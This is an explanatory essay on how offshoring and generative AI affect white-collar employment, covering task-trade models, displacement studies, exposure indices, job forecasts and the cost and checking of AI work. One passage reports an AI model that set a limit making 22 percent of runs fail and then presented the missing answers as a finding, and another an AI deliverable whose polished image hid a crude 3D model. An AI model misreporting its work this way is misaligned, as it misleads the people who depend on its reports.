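In *Trading Tasks* (2006), Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg showed that offshoring can benefit the group of workers whose tasks are easiest to move. They treat production as a long list of tasks. A company offshores a task if foreign labour is cheaper than labour at home, even after adding the extra cost of working at a distance. It saves almost nothing on the last task it moves, but more on all the others.

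Let *I* be the share of tasks that the company does abroad, and *c* their average cost as a fraction of what they would cost at home. The cost of all the tasks, relative to doing everything at home, is then

Ω = (1 − *I*) + *I* × *c*

If a company does 20 percent of its tasks abroad at 70 percent of the home cost, Ω, its cost relative to doing every task at home, is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.94. If better communications then let it do 24 percent of tasks abroad at 59 percent of the home cost, Ω falls to 0.76 + 0.24 × 0.59 = 0.90. The company saves about 4 percent, much as if its American workers had become 4 percent more productive. This productivity effect can raise pay by about 4 percent, because companies that save money expand and compete for workers.

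Two other effects can lower pay. When companies expand, the price of what they sell may fall relative to other prices, which makes their workers' labour worth less (the relative-price effect). The people who used to do the newly offshored tasks also need other work (the labour-supply effect). In the example, the share of tasks done at home falls from 80 to 76 percent, which frees 5 percent of the home workforce (0.04 / 0.80).

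For small changes, the percentage change in pay is

−(change in Ω) + *m* × (change in price) − *n* × (share of home workers freed)

*m* measures how strongly pay responds to the product's price, and *n* measures how far pay must fall for employers to hire the extra workers. The values in the table are only illustrations.

| Effect | Assumption | Change in pay |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Ω falls by 4% | +4.0% |
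| Relative price | Price falls by 1%, *m* = 1.5 | −1.5% |
| Labour supply | 5% of home workers freed, *n* = 0.4 | −2.0% |
| **Total** | | **+0.5%** |

If *n* were 0.6 instead of 0.4, the labour-supply effect would be −3 percent and pay would fall by 0.5 percent overall. In this theory, therefore, offshoring can raise pay but does not always do so.

Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg assume that everyone finds work, so in their model offshoring affects pay and not the number of jobs. Dropping that assumption, the number of home workers is

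*L* = *a* × (1 − *I*) × *Q*

where *a* is the labour needed to do all the tasks for one unit of output and *Q* is total output. When the share of tasks at home falls from 80 to 76 percent, output has to grow by 5.3 percent (0.80 / 0.76 = 1.053) to keep employment the same.

Crinò cites a company where output grew by far more than that. Information Management Consultants, of Reston, Virginia, wanted to develop software for biotechnology companies but could not do it profitably with American staff alone. It went ahead by having its Indian subsidiary do most of the coding, and came to employ six engineers in the United States for every one in India. Supporters of offshoring chose this example, so it shows that such an outcome is possible but not that it is usual.

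One objection is that the productivity effect depends on offshoring becoming cheaper for tasks that are already abroad. The internet cut costs for many kinds of work at once. A better document scanner, by contrast, would let companies send more forms to India without making their Indian call centres any cheaper. The companies would save little on tasks that had only just become worth moving, but the people who did those tasks at home would still need new jobs.

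Crinò's and Püschel's results also suggest that the benefits went largely to people whose work did not move abroad. The model assumes that workers within a broad group, such as all low-skilled workers, can move freely between tasks. But a bookkeeper cannot easily become a civil engineer, so offshoring can help skilled workers as a group while hurting those in the most tradable occupations.

### Services trade in both directions

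American offices also do work for customers abroad. In a comment published with Amiti and Wei's study, Feenstra noted that the United States sold more business services to other countries than it bought from them. By 2024 its surplus in all services was roughly $300 billion, but that figure includes tourism and royalties, so it doesn't measure office work alone.

A country can run a surplus in services trade and still lose jobs. Five consultants who each bill foreign clients $200,000 earn $1 million in exports. The same amount spent on data entry abroad could replace 25 American clerks who cost $40,000 each, and more if the foreign clerks are cheaper. The consultants and the clerks are also different people, often in different cities. In the final version of their study, Liu and Trefler found that service exports partly offset the effect of imports on unemployment and occupational switching,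 but their 2017 draft had found no significant effect from exports.

### What individual workers lost

Jensen and Kletzer, cited by Amiti and Wei, found that displaced service workers tended to be more skilled than displaced factory workers and to have earned more before losing their jobs, so they often had more to lose. Liu and Trefler's figures of 15 and 47 percent give a rough idea of the immediate damage, but they don't show what happened over a career.

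The best evidence on careers comes from Sweden and concerns occupations that shrank mainly because of technology. Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, used old and new editions of the US government's careers guide to identify occupations in which employment had fallen by at least 25 percent since the mid-1980s. They then used Swedish population records to follow people who had worked in those occupations in 1985 and compare their earnings up to 2013 with those of similar people in other occupations. Employment in the declining occupations grew more slowly in Sweden too, by some 18 to 33 percent over the period.

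Over 28 years, people who started in a declining occupation earned about 5 percent less than others of the same age, sex, education, income and location, and about 2 percent less than people in similar occupations and industries. These losses equal between half a year and a year and a half of average pay. Edin and colleagues treat 2 to 5 percent as an upper limit because workers in other occupations probably gained from the same technology, which would widen the gap without reducing the pay of people in declining occupations.

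| | Loss over 28 years | Roughly equal to |
|---|---|---|
| All workers in declining occupations | 2–5% of earnings | 7–17 months' pay |
| Lowest-paid third within each occupation | 8–11% of earnings | 27–37 months' pay |

The lowest-paid workers had higher losses, perhaps because they take longer to find a new occupation or are the first to lose their jobs. A simple theory predicts the opposite. If computers replace typists, the best typists should lose more pay than the worst, who can earn about as much as cashiers. Unemployment accounted for about a third of the working time that people in declining occupations lost, and retraining for just under a tenth. Some middle-aged workers also retired slightly earlier.

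The Swedish losses look much smaller than Liu and Trefler's 15 percent partly because they are averages for everyone who started in a declining occupation, including people who stayed or moved to something better. Liu and Trefler's 1 percent average loss is the closer comparison. The Swedish declines also took place over decades, so attrition could often replace layoffs. Losses were worse during recessions, when moving was presumably harder.

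Sweden had strong unions and spent heavily on retraining, which may have limited the damage. But an earlier study by the same group found similarly modest average losses in the United States, though it measured them less precisely.

### Help for displaced workers

Trade adjustment assistance, a federal programme of retraining and financial help, excluded most office workers during the main years of service offshoring. After James Fusco and other programmers sued to join, the Labor Department agreed in 2006 to count software as an "article" even when it was not on a disc. Congress extended the programme to service workers in general in the 2009 economic stimulus law. From that May, people could apply if their employer had lost business to imported services or moved its own service work abroad.

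The wider coverage lapsed and returned several times. It ended again in July 2021, and a year later the Labor Department stopped approving new groups of workers of any kind.

Evidence on whether the programme helped is conflicting and comes mostly from factory workers. A 2012 evaluation by the research firm Mathematica for the Labor Department found that participants still earned less than similar unemployed workers four years after losing their jobs, partly because they had spent time in training. The economist Benjamin Hyman later compared people whose applications had been assigned, largely by chance, to lenient or strict government investigators. Hyman found that approval raised earnings by about $50,000 over ten years, although the yearly advantage had disappeared by the end. Hyman's method is more convincing because people who choose to enter a retraining programme may have worse prospects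 to begin with. Neither study establishes how well the programme worked for programmers or call centre staff.

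## What is forecast for AI and what employment data show so far

Economists studying offshoring had years of records, but generative AI, which produces text and code on request, came into wide use only after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. There is therefore still little evidence of its effect on jobs, though there are many forecasts. As with offshoring, some forecasters estimate how many jobs AI could affect, and others estimate how many will disappear.

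Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University made the best-known early estimate of how many US jobs could be automated, in 2013. In 2023, Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues scored US occupations by their exposure to language models, the AI behind chatbots. In 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, gave a much-quoted warning about entry-level office jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of economists, AI specialists and people with a record of accurate forecasting. In *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) of McKinsey estimate how many Americans may need a new occupation. The official forecasts for comparison come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

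| Forecaster | Number | What the number covers | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Jobs AI could affect** | | | |
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | 47% | US jobs at high risk of automation | Perhaps a decade or two |
| Eloundou and colleagues, 2023 | 28% | US workers in occupations with exposure above one half | No date |
| **Jobs lost or workers displaced** | | | |
| Amodei, 2025 | Half | Entry-level office jobs | One to five years |
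| Forecasting Research Institute, economists | 10 million | Fall in the US labour force due to AI, if AI progress is very fast | By 2050 |
| McKinsey, 2026 | 11 million | US workers who may need a new occupation, for any reason | About ten years |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 762,000 | Net fall in US office and administrative support jobs, for any reason | 2024 to 2034 |

### Frey and Osborne's 47 percent

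Frey and Osborne worked with a group of AI researchers to label 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model to predict those labels from nine job characteristics in O*NET, such as originality and manual dexterity, and used it to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations. Their 47 percent figure is the share of jobs in occupations with a probability above 70 percent. Like Blinder, they did not forecast how many of those jobs would be lost.

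Many people read the number as a forecast anyway. In his 2022 article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Michael Handel treated it as a 47 percent fall in jobs over 20 years, or roughly a quarter each decade. Between 1999 and 2018, only 15 percent of occupations shrank that fast, and those occupations held 9 percent of all jobs in 1999.

The 27 occupations that Handel collected from writing on automation, including truck drivers, lawyers and fast food workers, grew by 7.5 percent between 2008 and 2018, slightly faster than total employment. Programmers and telemarketers were among the exceptions, but both occupations had been shrinking since at least 1999. Total US employment rose from 150.9 million in 2008 to 170.0 million in 2024, according to *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026). But the second decade of Frey and Osborne's forecast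 runs to 2033, and chatbots arrived only at the end of the first.

### How to calculate exposure

Eloundou and colleagues rated tasks instead of whole occupations. They used the language model GPT-4 to classify each task in O*NET by whether AI could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could save that much time, ½ if it would need additional software, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure is the weighted average of its tasks' scores.

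Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, introduced Anthropic's alternative, observed exposure, which also depends on whether people already use AI for a task. A task counts only if Eloundou's score is at least ½ and the task appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. It counts fully if AI does it alone, half if AI only helps a person do it, and somewhere in between if use is mixed. Massenkoff and McCrory then weight each task by Claude's estimate of its share of working time.

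The figures below are for an imaginary accounts clerk, using shares of time as the weights for both measures.

| Task | Share of time | Eloundou's score | Adds to exposure | Use of AI at work | Adds to observed exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing in figures from invoices | 40% | 1 | 40 points | Automated | 40 points |
| Writing to customers who pay late | 20% | 1 | 20 points | Helps a person | 10 points |
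| Matching payments in the firm's own system | 30% | ½ | 15 points | Too rare to count | 0 |
| Taking cheques to the bank | 10% | 0 | 0 | None | 0 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **75%** | | **50%** |

The two measures can be much further apart in real occupations. For computer and mathematical work, exposure is 94 percent and observed exposure is 33 percent. Some of the difference comes from legal limits, missing software or the need for a person to check the result. For example, Eloundou's measure rates authorising prescription refills as fully exposed, but Massenkoff and McCrory did not observe anyone using Claude for it. Observed exposure can also be too low because it leaves out people who use other companies' AI.

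Computer programmers and data entry keyers, the two occupations at the top of Blinder's index, also have high observed exposure, at 75 percent (the highest of any occupation) and 67 percent respectively. About 30 percent of American workers, including cooks and motorcycle mechanics, have no observed exposure. Blinder's scores had almost no relationship with pay or education, but observed exposure is higher in better-paid work. Just before ChatGPT appeared, the most exposed quarter of workers earned 47 percent more on average than those with no exposure and were almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree.

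Massenkoff and McCrory cite the offshorability forecast as a reason for humility about their own measure. They write that the forecast classified about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable, but most of those jobs were still growing healthily a decade later. That is a fair summary of the total, although the most offshorable occupations in Ozimek's data did lose jobs.

They also compared observed exposure with the government's employment projections to 2034. For every ten percentage points of additional exposure, projected growth over the decade was 0.6 points lower. For programmers, this implies growth 4.5 points lower than for an occupation with no exposure. The relationship is weak, and the government's past forecasts for programmers were badly wrong, so the comparison only modestly supports the measure.

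### How far the measures disagree

The value of ½ for tasks that need additional software has no empirical basis and reflects a choice about how much credit to give AI for tools that companies have not yet built. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) replaced ½ with other values and recalculated the number of Americans in occupations with exposure above one half. They did this for Eloundou's scores and for their own index, in which seven newer AI models rated each task after reading relevant news and research. They then weighted the seven models' scores to match actual use of Claude more closely.

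| Score for tasks that need additional software | Workers exposed, Eloundou's scores | Workers exposed, Mouchel and colleagues' index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 8.6 million |
| ½ (the usual choice) | 36.2 million | 30.1 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 45.0 million |

Scores for individual occupations can also change a lot. Court reporters fall from 96 percent exposure under Eloundou's measure to 21 percent in the new index, while paralegals rise from 53 to 86 percent. The new scores are not always better. Almost a quarter of the tasks that people are known to use Claude for count as unexposed in the new index, often because AI helps with a small part of the task but doesn't halve the total time.

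A stricter definition of exposure gives still smaller numbers. *AI and jobs*, a research review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), puts the share of jobs with high exposure at 5.5 percent in rich countries and 0.4 percent in poor ones. It adds that few studies estimate how many jobs AI might create, so exposure figures cannot show the net effect on employment.

The measures agree much better on which occupations are most exposed than on how many jobs are exposed. Across occupations, Mouchel and colleagues' index has a rank correlation of 0.91 with Eloundou's. Estimates of offshorability showed the opposite pattern, with different methods giving similar totals but putting different occupations near the top. Part of the agreement on AI may be due to the raters, since AI models trained on similar text could share the same mistakes. However, *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving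 Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.73 between Eloundou's scores and the share of workers in each occupation who say they use AI. Exposure is therefore more useful for comparing occupations than for counting threatened jobs.

### Forecasts of lost jobs

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent. In an American labour force of about 173 million, that rate would mean roughly 17 to 35 million people out of work. He repeated the forecast about entry-level jobs in January 2026. Amodei gave no calculation that others could check, and the five years run until 2030.

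The economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected much smaller effects. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the institute surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents gave probabilities for how advanced AI would be in 2030, then forecast the state of the economy.

On average, economists gave a 14 percent chance to rapid progress, in which AI outperforms all software engineers and can run a company as well as a competent chief executive. They gave 47 percent to moderate progress, in which AI can complete coding tasks that would take a person five days, and 39 percent to slower progress. AI specialists gave moderate and rapid progress a combined 62 percent, almost the same as the economists' 61 percent, so doubt about the technology does not explain why economists expected small effects. Some economists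 thought that companies would take decades to reorganise around AI, as they had with electricity, or that shortages of power and chips would slow AI down.

Economists expected that, if AI progress was rapid, labour force participation (the share of adults who work or are looking for work) would fall from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 59.1 percent in 2030 and 55 percent in 2050. They attributed about half of the fall to AI. At about 2.76 million people per percentage point, the fall by 2050 would be 21 million people, about 10 million of them because of AI. Unemployment would be only about 6 percent, because people who stop looking for work do not count as unemployed. The economists were very unsure of these forecasts, with a typical range for participation in 2050 of 45.5 to 61 percent, and they made them before most of the AI models of 2026 had appeared.

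McKinsey's estimate of 11 million workers ranges from 6 million to 16 million, depending on how fast companies adopt automation. Only about one in seven of these workers could move to a growing occupation with little or no retraining. More than 70 percent of the declining jobs are in the lower-paid two-fifths of the workforce, especially in office support, shops and transport. Better-paid workers score higher on measures of AI exposure, but those measures also count tasks where AI makes a worker more productive, and McKinsey's estimate includes other kinds of automation as well as AI.

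The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected total employment to grow by 3.1 percent between 2024 and 2034, to 175.2 million, and office and administrative support jobs to fall by 3.9 percent. It has since moved its projection period forward by a year.

### Unemployment and hiring

Massenkoff and McCrory found no clear rise in unemployment among workers exposed to AI. They used the Current Population Survey to compare the most exposed quarter of workers with those who had no exposure, and found that the gap between the two groups' unemployment rates had hardly changed since ChatGPT appeared. Their method could detect a difference of about one percentage point but could miss a smaller rise. It would therefore have shown a white-collar equivalent of the 2007–09 recession, which would double the exposed group's unemployment from 3 to 6 percent.

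Dominski and colleagues later used the same survey with data to June 2026 and also found no significant change overall. But among college graduates, unemployment rose by about half a percentage point more in occupations where AI exposure had increased by 12 points more on a 100-point scale. Twelve points is roughly the difference between the average clerical occupation and the average computer occupation. The number of graduates aged 30 to 49 working in these occupations also rose, so more people were finding such jobs and more were losing them.

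Hiring of young people has weakened more clearly. Massenkoff and McCrory calculated the share of people aged 22 to 25 who started a job in an exposed occupation each month. After ChatGPT's release, that share averaged 14 percent lower than in 2022, relative to entry into unexposed occupations. The result is only just statistically significant, and they found no such fall among people over 25. The labels on the original chart of these rates were reversed until Anthropic corrected them three days after publication, TechInformed reports.

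A fall in hiring can leave the unemployment rate of an occupation unchanged. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 workers under 26, and 30 percent of them leave each year because they find other jobs or turn 26. Employers normally hire 300 replacements. If they lay nobody off but hire 14 percent fewer replacements, or 258 a year, the number of young workers falls to 958 after one year and 908 after three, and eventually settles at 860.

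The survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so no occupation's unemployment rate includes a graduate who has never worked. A graduate who takes a job in a café counts as employed, and one who returns to college leaves the labour force. Offshoring was equally hard to see when companies did their new hiring abroad.

### Payroll records of young workers

The most influential evidence of a decline comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for other employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, 2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into fifths by Eloundou's measure.

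Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three fifths. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap had been 15 percent. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent.

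The reduction came mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissing more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where people mainly use it as an aid. This is some of the best evidence that AI is involved, since there is no obvious reason a general slump in office work would affect the two groups of occupations differently.

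The 19 percent is a gap in employment between two groups of occupations, not the share of jobs that AI has eliminated. A young person who becomes a nurse instead of a claims clerk widens the gap twice, by lowering employment in one group and raising it in the other. The sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that the gap also shrinks when they adjust for education. Estimates that adjust for changes in each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the method used.

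Dominski and colleagues found a similar decline in national data. Between early 2023 and early 2026, an additional 12 points of exposure was associated with a decline of about 8 percent in the number of workers under 30. The difference in exposure between the most and least exposed quarters of occupations is 2.6 times as large, which implies an employment gap of about 19 percent, though for a wider age group than in the ADP study. For periods ending in 2025, the same 12 points was associated with a decline of only 3 to 5 percent, so the larger figure depends heavily on the first half of 2026.

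Their results also differ from the usual picture of who is affected. The decline was about 10 percent among young people without a college degree, while the estimate for young graduates was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Office and administrative support occupations accounted for 42 percent of the effect, with customer service representatives alone accounting for about a quarter of the effect. Computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 2 percent. About two-fifths of the effect came from less exposed comparison occupations, such as nursing, where employment of young people held up or grew.

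### The whole labour market

If AI were replacing office workers on a large scale, the mix of occupations should be changing unusually fast. The Budget Lab at Yale tracks how much this mix changes. For example, if clerks fell from 10 to 8 percent of all workers and nurses rose from 5 to 7 percent, the mix would have changed by two percentage points. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* reports that the lab found the mix mostly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reports that, in a later update, the mix was changing somewhat faster than in the first months of earlier technologies, but the change was broadly similar to those seen as computers spread in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s.

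This does not contradict the evidence on young workers, because an employer who replaces two beginners with two experienced people in the same occupation does not change the occupational mix.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reported a more worrying estimate in November 2026. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US calculated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend predicted. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The remaining 800,000 are jobs that the trend predicted but the economy never added.

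The report attributes the gap to people employers never hired, and suggests AI as a possible cause. The lack of hiring would explain why unemployment has not risen more. Even if all 1.5 million people were looking for work, they would add less than one percentage point to the unemployment rate, and many have presumably found other jobs. But the estimate depends on the trend used for comparison. Handel noted that American job growth had been slowing for years because the working-age population was growing more slowly. If white-collar job growth would have slowed for the same reason, the true gap is smaller than 1.5 million.

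### Other explanations

Neither higher interest rates nor cutbacks at technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic seems sufficient to explain the decline among young workers, although rates rose sharply and the cutbacks began around the time ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found a gap after accounting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and after excluding technology firms and computer occupations. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked.

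Over-hiring does not readily explain the decline among young workers in exposed occupations. By November 2022, their employment relative to other young workers had already returned to roughly its pre-pandemic level, and it later fell below that level. Over-hiring could explain more of the fall of 700,000 white-collar jobs since April 2023, because that starting point came soon after the hiring boom. It would not explain why white-collar employment has dropped below its pre-pandemic trend, unless that trend was already too steep.

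Remote work is a stronger alternative explanation. Training beginners is harder when colleagues work from home, so employers may prefer experienced people. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI are also easy to do remotely. Dominski and colleagues cite an estimate that remote work explains about two-thirds of the rise in unemployment among young graduates, and another study in which the apparent effect of AI falls to about zero after allowing for remote work. In their own data, the 8 percent decline hardly changes when they allow for the growth of remote work in each occupation, but shrinks to between 4 and 6 percent when they also allow for how common remote work is there. Offshoring could account for some of that difference, since many remote jobs can also be moved offshore.

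The timing also casts some doubt on AI as the cause. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers date the fall in hiring of young exposed workers in the United States and Britain to 2022, while ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November that year. Jed Kolko, an economist at the Peterson Institute, makes a similar point in EconoFact's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2026). Kolko also suspects that economists and journalists blame AI too readily because they fear for their own jobs. However, Dominski and colleagues found no decline among young workers in exposed occupations when they compared the year to September 2022 with the same months three years earlier.

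Evidence from other countries is another reason for caution. Studies of official records in Finland and Norway found little effect on young workers, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report effects smaller than 1 percent in Denmark. Employers in these countries can buy the same AI as American employers, but they may have been slower to use it, or American employers may be hiring fewer beginners partly for other reasons.

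## How AI compares with offshoring in speed and scale

Offshoring grew only as fast as companies could find people abroad, train them and learn to manage them. AI is limited instead by computing power and, usually, by the need for someone to check its output. Both limits are easing, so AI could displace more office workers than offshoring did, and do it sooner. Economists who discuss this often compare AI with the China shock, the loss of American factory jobs to Chinese imports, rather than with service offshoring.

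### Foreign workers and computing power

A company that wanted to move 1,000 jobs to India had to hire roughly 1,000 suitable people there. As more foreign companies competed for the same graduates, wages rose and the saving on each job shrank. An AI developer trains a model once and can then run as many copies as it has chips and electricity for.

Adam Ozimek, who tested Blinder's index in 2019, is now chief economist of the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation. He thinks limited computing power will hold AI back. In *China Shock vs the AI Shock* (2026), an episode of the podcast The New Bazaar, he argued that data centres take time to build and already face political opposition, and that enough computing power to replace 5 to 15 million workers would push up the price of AI and energy. The group's *AI versus the China Shock*, which he wrote with two colleagues, adds that prices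 of information processing equipment have been rising at their fastest pace since 1959. More expensive equipment could therefore slow AI, much as higher wages in Bangalore slowed offshoring.

So far, more expensive equipment has not stopped AI from getting cheaper. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 at a lower price than the version it replaced. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the price as $8 per million tokens (words or parts of words) read and $40 per million written.

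The cost of a finished piece of work is a more useful measure. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test in which AI agents attempt real freelance projects, such as floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with the work of the professional who was originally paid for the project. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the test has 240 projects, which represent more than 6,000 hours of human work worth over $140,000, or an average of about 25 hours and $583 each. Scale AI, which helped to build the test, gives a median of around 11.5 hours and $200.

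In July 2026 the test's other developer, the Center for AI Safety, set a spending limit of $150 per project for an earlier model, Claude Fable 5. That limit works out to $6 per hour of professional work for the average project and $13 for the median project, while the professionals earned about $17 to $23 an hour. But most of the model's attempts failed, and a client would have had to pay for those too.

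| | Automation rate | Most it could spend per project | Cost per acceptable project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, July 2026 | 8.3% | $50 | $602 |
| Claude Fable 5, July 2026 | 15.8% | $150 | $949 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | $150 (assumed) | $363 |
| Human professional (average) | – | – | $583 |

The last column is the spending limit divided by the automation rate. It overstates the cost of AI because agents did not always reach the limit, but it also leaves out the cost of sorting good results from bad ones. On these assumptions, AI was more expensive than a professional in July and cheaper by November, almost entirely because it failed less often.

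### Coordination and checking

AI avoids most of the contracts, travel and handovers that offshoring required, but the client still has to notice any problems with the result.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, gave AI models tasks that its staff regularly do and scored the results against the standards it would apply to an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best models met 65 percent of the requirements on average, but Epoch would still have rejected or revised every piece of this work. For example, when the model GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing.

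A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, met the standard for employees. But the staff had dropped one of the tasks in the first test, making basic charts, because AI could now usually do it on the first attempt, and they have partly automated that step in their daily work.

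AI cannot yet reliably check the work of other AI. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the freelance projects and tuned it to agree with human judges on the work of older models. The Center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that when GPT-5.5, a newer model, did the projects, the automated judge accepted 17.9 percent of them and human judges accepted 6.25 percent. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the three-dimensional model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A judge had to open the three-dimensional model in the right software to see this.

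The time spent checking helps to explain why a better model can have little effect for a while and then a large one. Let *k* be the time it takes to check a piece of work, as a share of the time it takes to do it, and let *q* be the share of AI's work that is good enough to use. If the worker has to start again whenever AI fails, the time needed with AI, relative to the time without it, is

*k* + (1 − *q*)

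Suppose that checking takes a fifth of the time.

| Share of AI's work good enough to use | Time needed | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 15.8% | 0.2 + 0.842 = 1.04 | 4% more |
| 41.3% | 0.2 + 0.587 = 0.79 | 21% less |
| 80% | 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.40 | 60% less |
| 95% | 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25 | 75% less |

A company would lose time by using AI that performed as Fable 5 did on the freelance test, but would save a fifth of the time if the AI performed as Fable 5.2 did. In practice, workers can often repair a failed attempt, so the saving starts at a lower success rate and grows more smoothly. Above a success rate of 80 percent, most of the remaining time goes on checking, and the company saves more by checking only a sample.

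Liability may keep people checking AI's work even after it is accurate enough not to need checking. An Indian supplier could guarantee a standard of work in its contract and compensate the client for falling short, whereas a company that uses AI may have to bear the cost of mistakes itself. In licensed work such as radiology, a qualified person also still has to sign off.

### The range of tasks

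Companies could offshore work only if it needed no physical presence and there was enough of it to justify the effort. AI can take over a ten-minute task in the middle of someone's day. It therefore affects more jobs than offshoring did, but often takes over only part of each.

The Economic Innovation Group used scores that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023 to estimate how exposed American workers are to AI. About 27 percent work in occupations where AI could do at least half the tasks in half the time, but fewer than 1 percent work in occupations where it could do 90 percent of the tasks that quickly. Blinder's conservative estimate of the share of jobs that could be offshored, excluding factory jobs, was 15 percent.

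The scores are old for such a fast-moving technology, but they are less outdated than their age suggests because they account for software that companies had not yet built. Mouchel and colleagues' index, based on newer models, gives a somewhat lower number of exposed workers.

The scores rate most physical work as beyond AI's reach, which may be out of date. The industry analyst Hinchcliffe (2026) reports in *The Looming Labor Cliff* that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent on a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, against 29.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra. He cautions that success in a simulation is far from a fleet of working robots. But if capable robots become cheap, the 27 percent figure will be too low, and AI could affect cooks and mechanics, whose jobs could never have been offshored.

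### When the substitute is a machine

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), distinguish three effects of automation on the demand for labour. Machines take over tasks that people used to do (the displacement effect). Lower costs let companies produce more, which creates demand for people in the remaining tasks (the productivity effect). Technology also creates tasks that people do better than machines (the reinstatement effect). Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg's model of offshoring also includes a productivity effect, but not the creation of new tasks.

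Total pay is the value of output multiplied by the share that goes to workers. For example, if a company produces $100 million of output a year and 60% of that goes to its workers, total pay is $60 million.

| | Workers' share | Output | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60% | $100 million | $60.0 million |
| AI takes over a tenth of the work | 54% | $100 million | $54.0 million |
| Lower costs raise output by 4% | 54% | $104 million | $56.2 million |
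| New tasks raise workers' share | 56% | $104 million | $58.2 million |

Total pay falls by about 3 percent. It would stay the same if output grew by 7 percent, or if new tasks raised the workers' share to 57.7 percent.

The same arithmetic works for offshoring if one counts only the workers at home, but the productivity effect can be larger when the substitute is a machine, because the company no longer pays anyone for the hours it saves. The effect can also be tiny with what Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" technologies, which they warn are only slightly cheaper than the people they replace and so displace workers without saving much. AI would save the average client over a third at $363 a project but only 6 percent at $550, and it would displace the same freelancer at either price.

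The new-task effect is less certain for AI, because agents can already do some of the specifying and checking that American programmers took up when coding moved to India. A new task creates lasting jobs only if people continue to do it better or more cheaply than AI, and there will be fewer such tasks as AI's abilities widen. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that new tasks roughly made up for displacement in the four decades after the Second World War but fell behind from the late 1980s, before generative AI.

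Some evidence suggests that AI is also creating work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (2026), a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that clients were asking for new combinations of skills and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Both companies benefit from that message, and the loss of ordinary projects could still outweigh the gains from bigger AI projects.

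Economists disagree about whether AI will lead to more or fewer jobs. On a panel surveyed by The Wall Street Journal, five expected a net loss, including Acemoglu and Restrepo, while eight expected no change and two expected a gain. All thought that AI would raise productivity. Bharat Chandar, a co-author of the payroll study of young workers, was also among the five. Chandar explains in *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor* that the loss, perhaps 50 years ahead, would come from many people being rich enough to choose not to work, rather than from mass unemployment. Chandar thinks there will still be jobs for people to do because production depends on "weak links", essential tasks that technology cannot perform.

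### Fast progress and slower adoption

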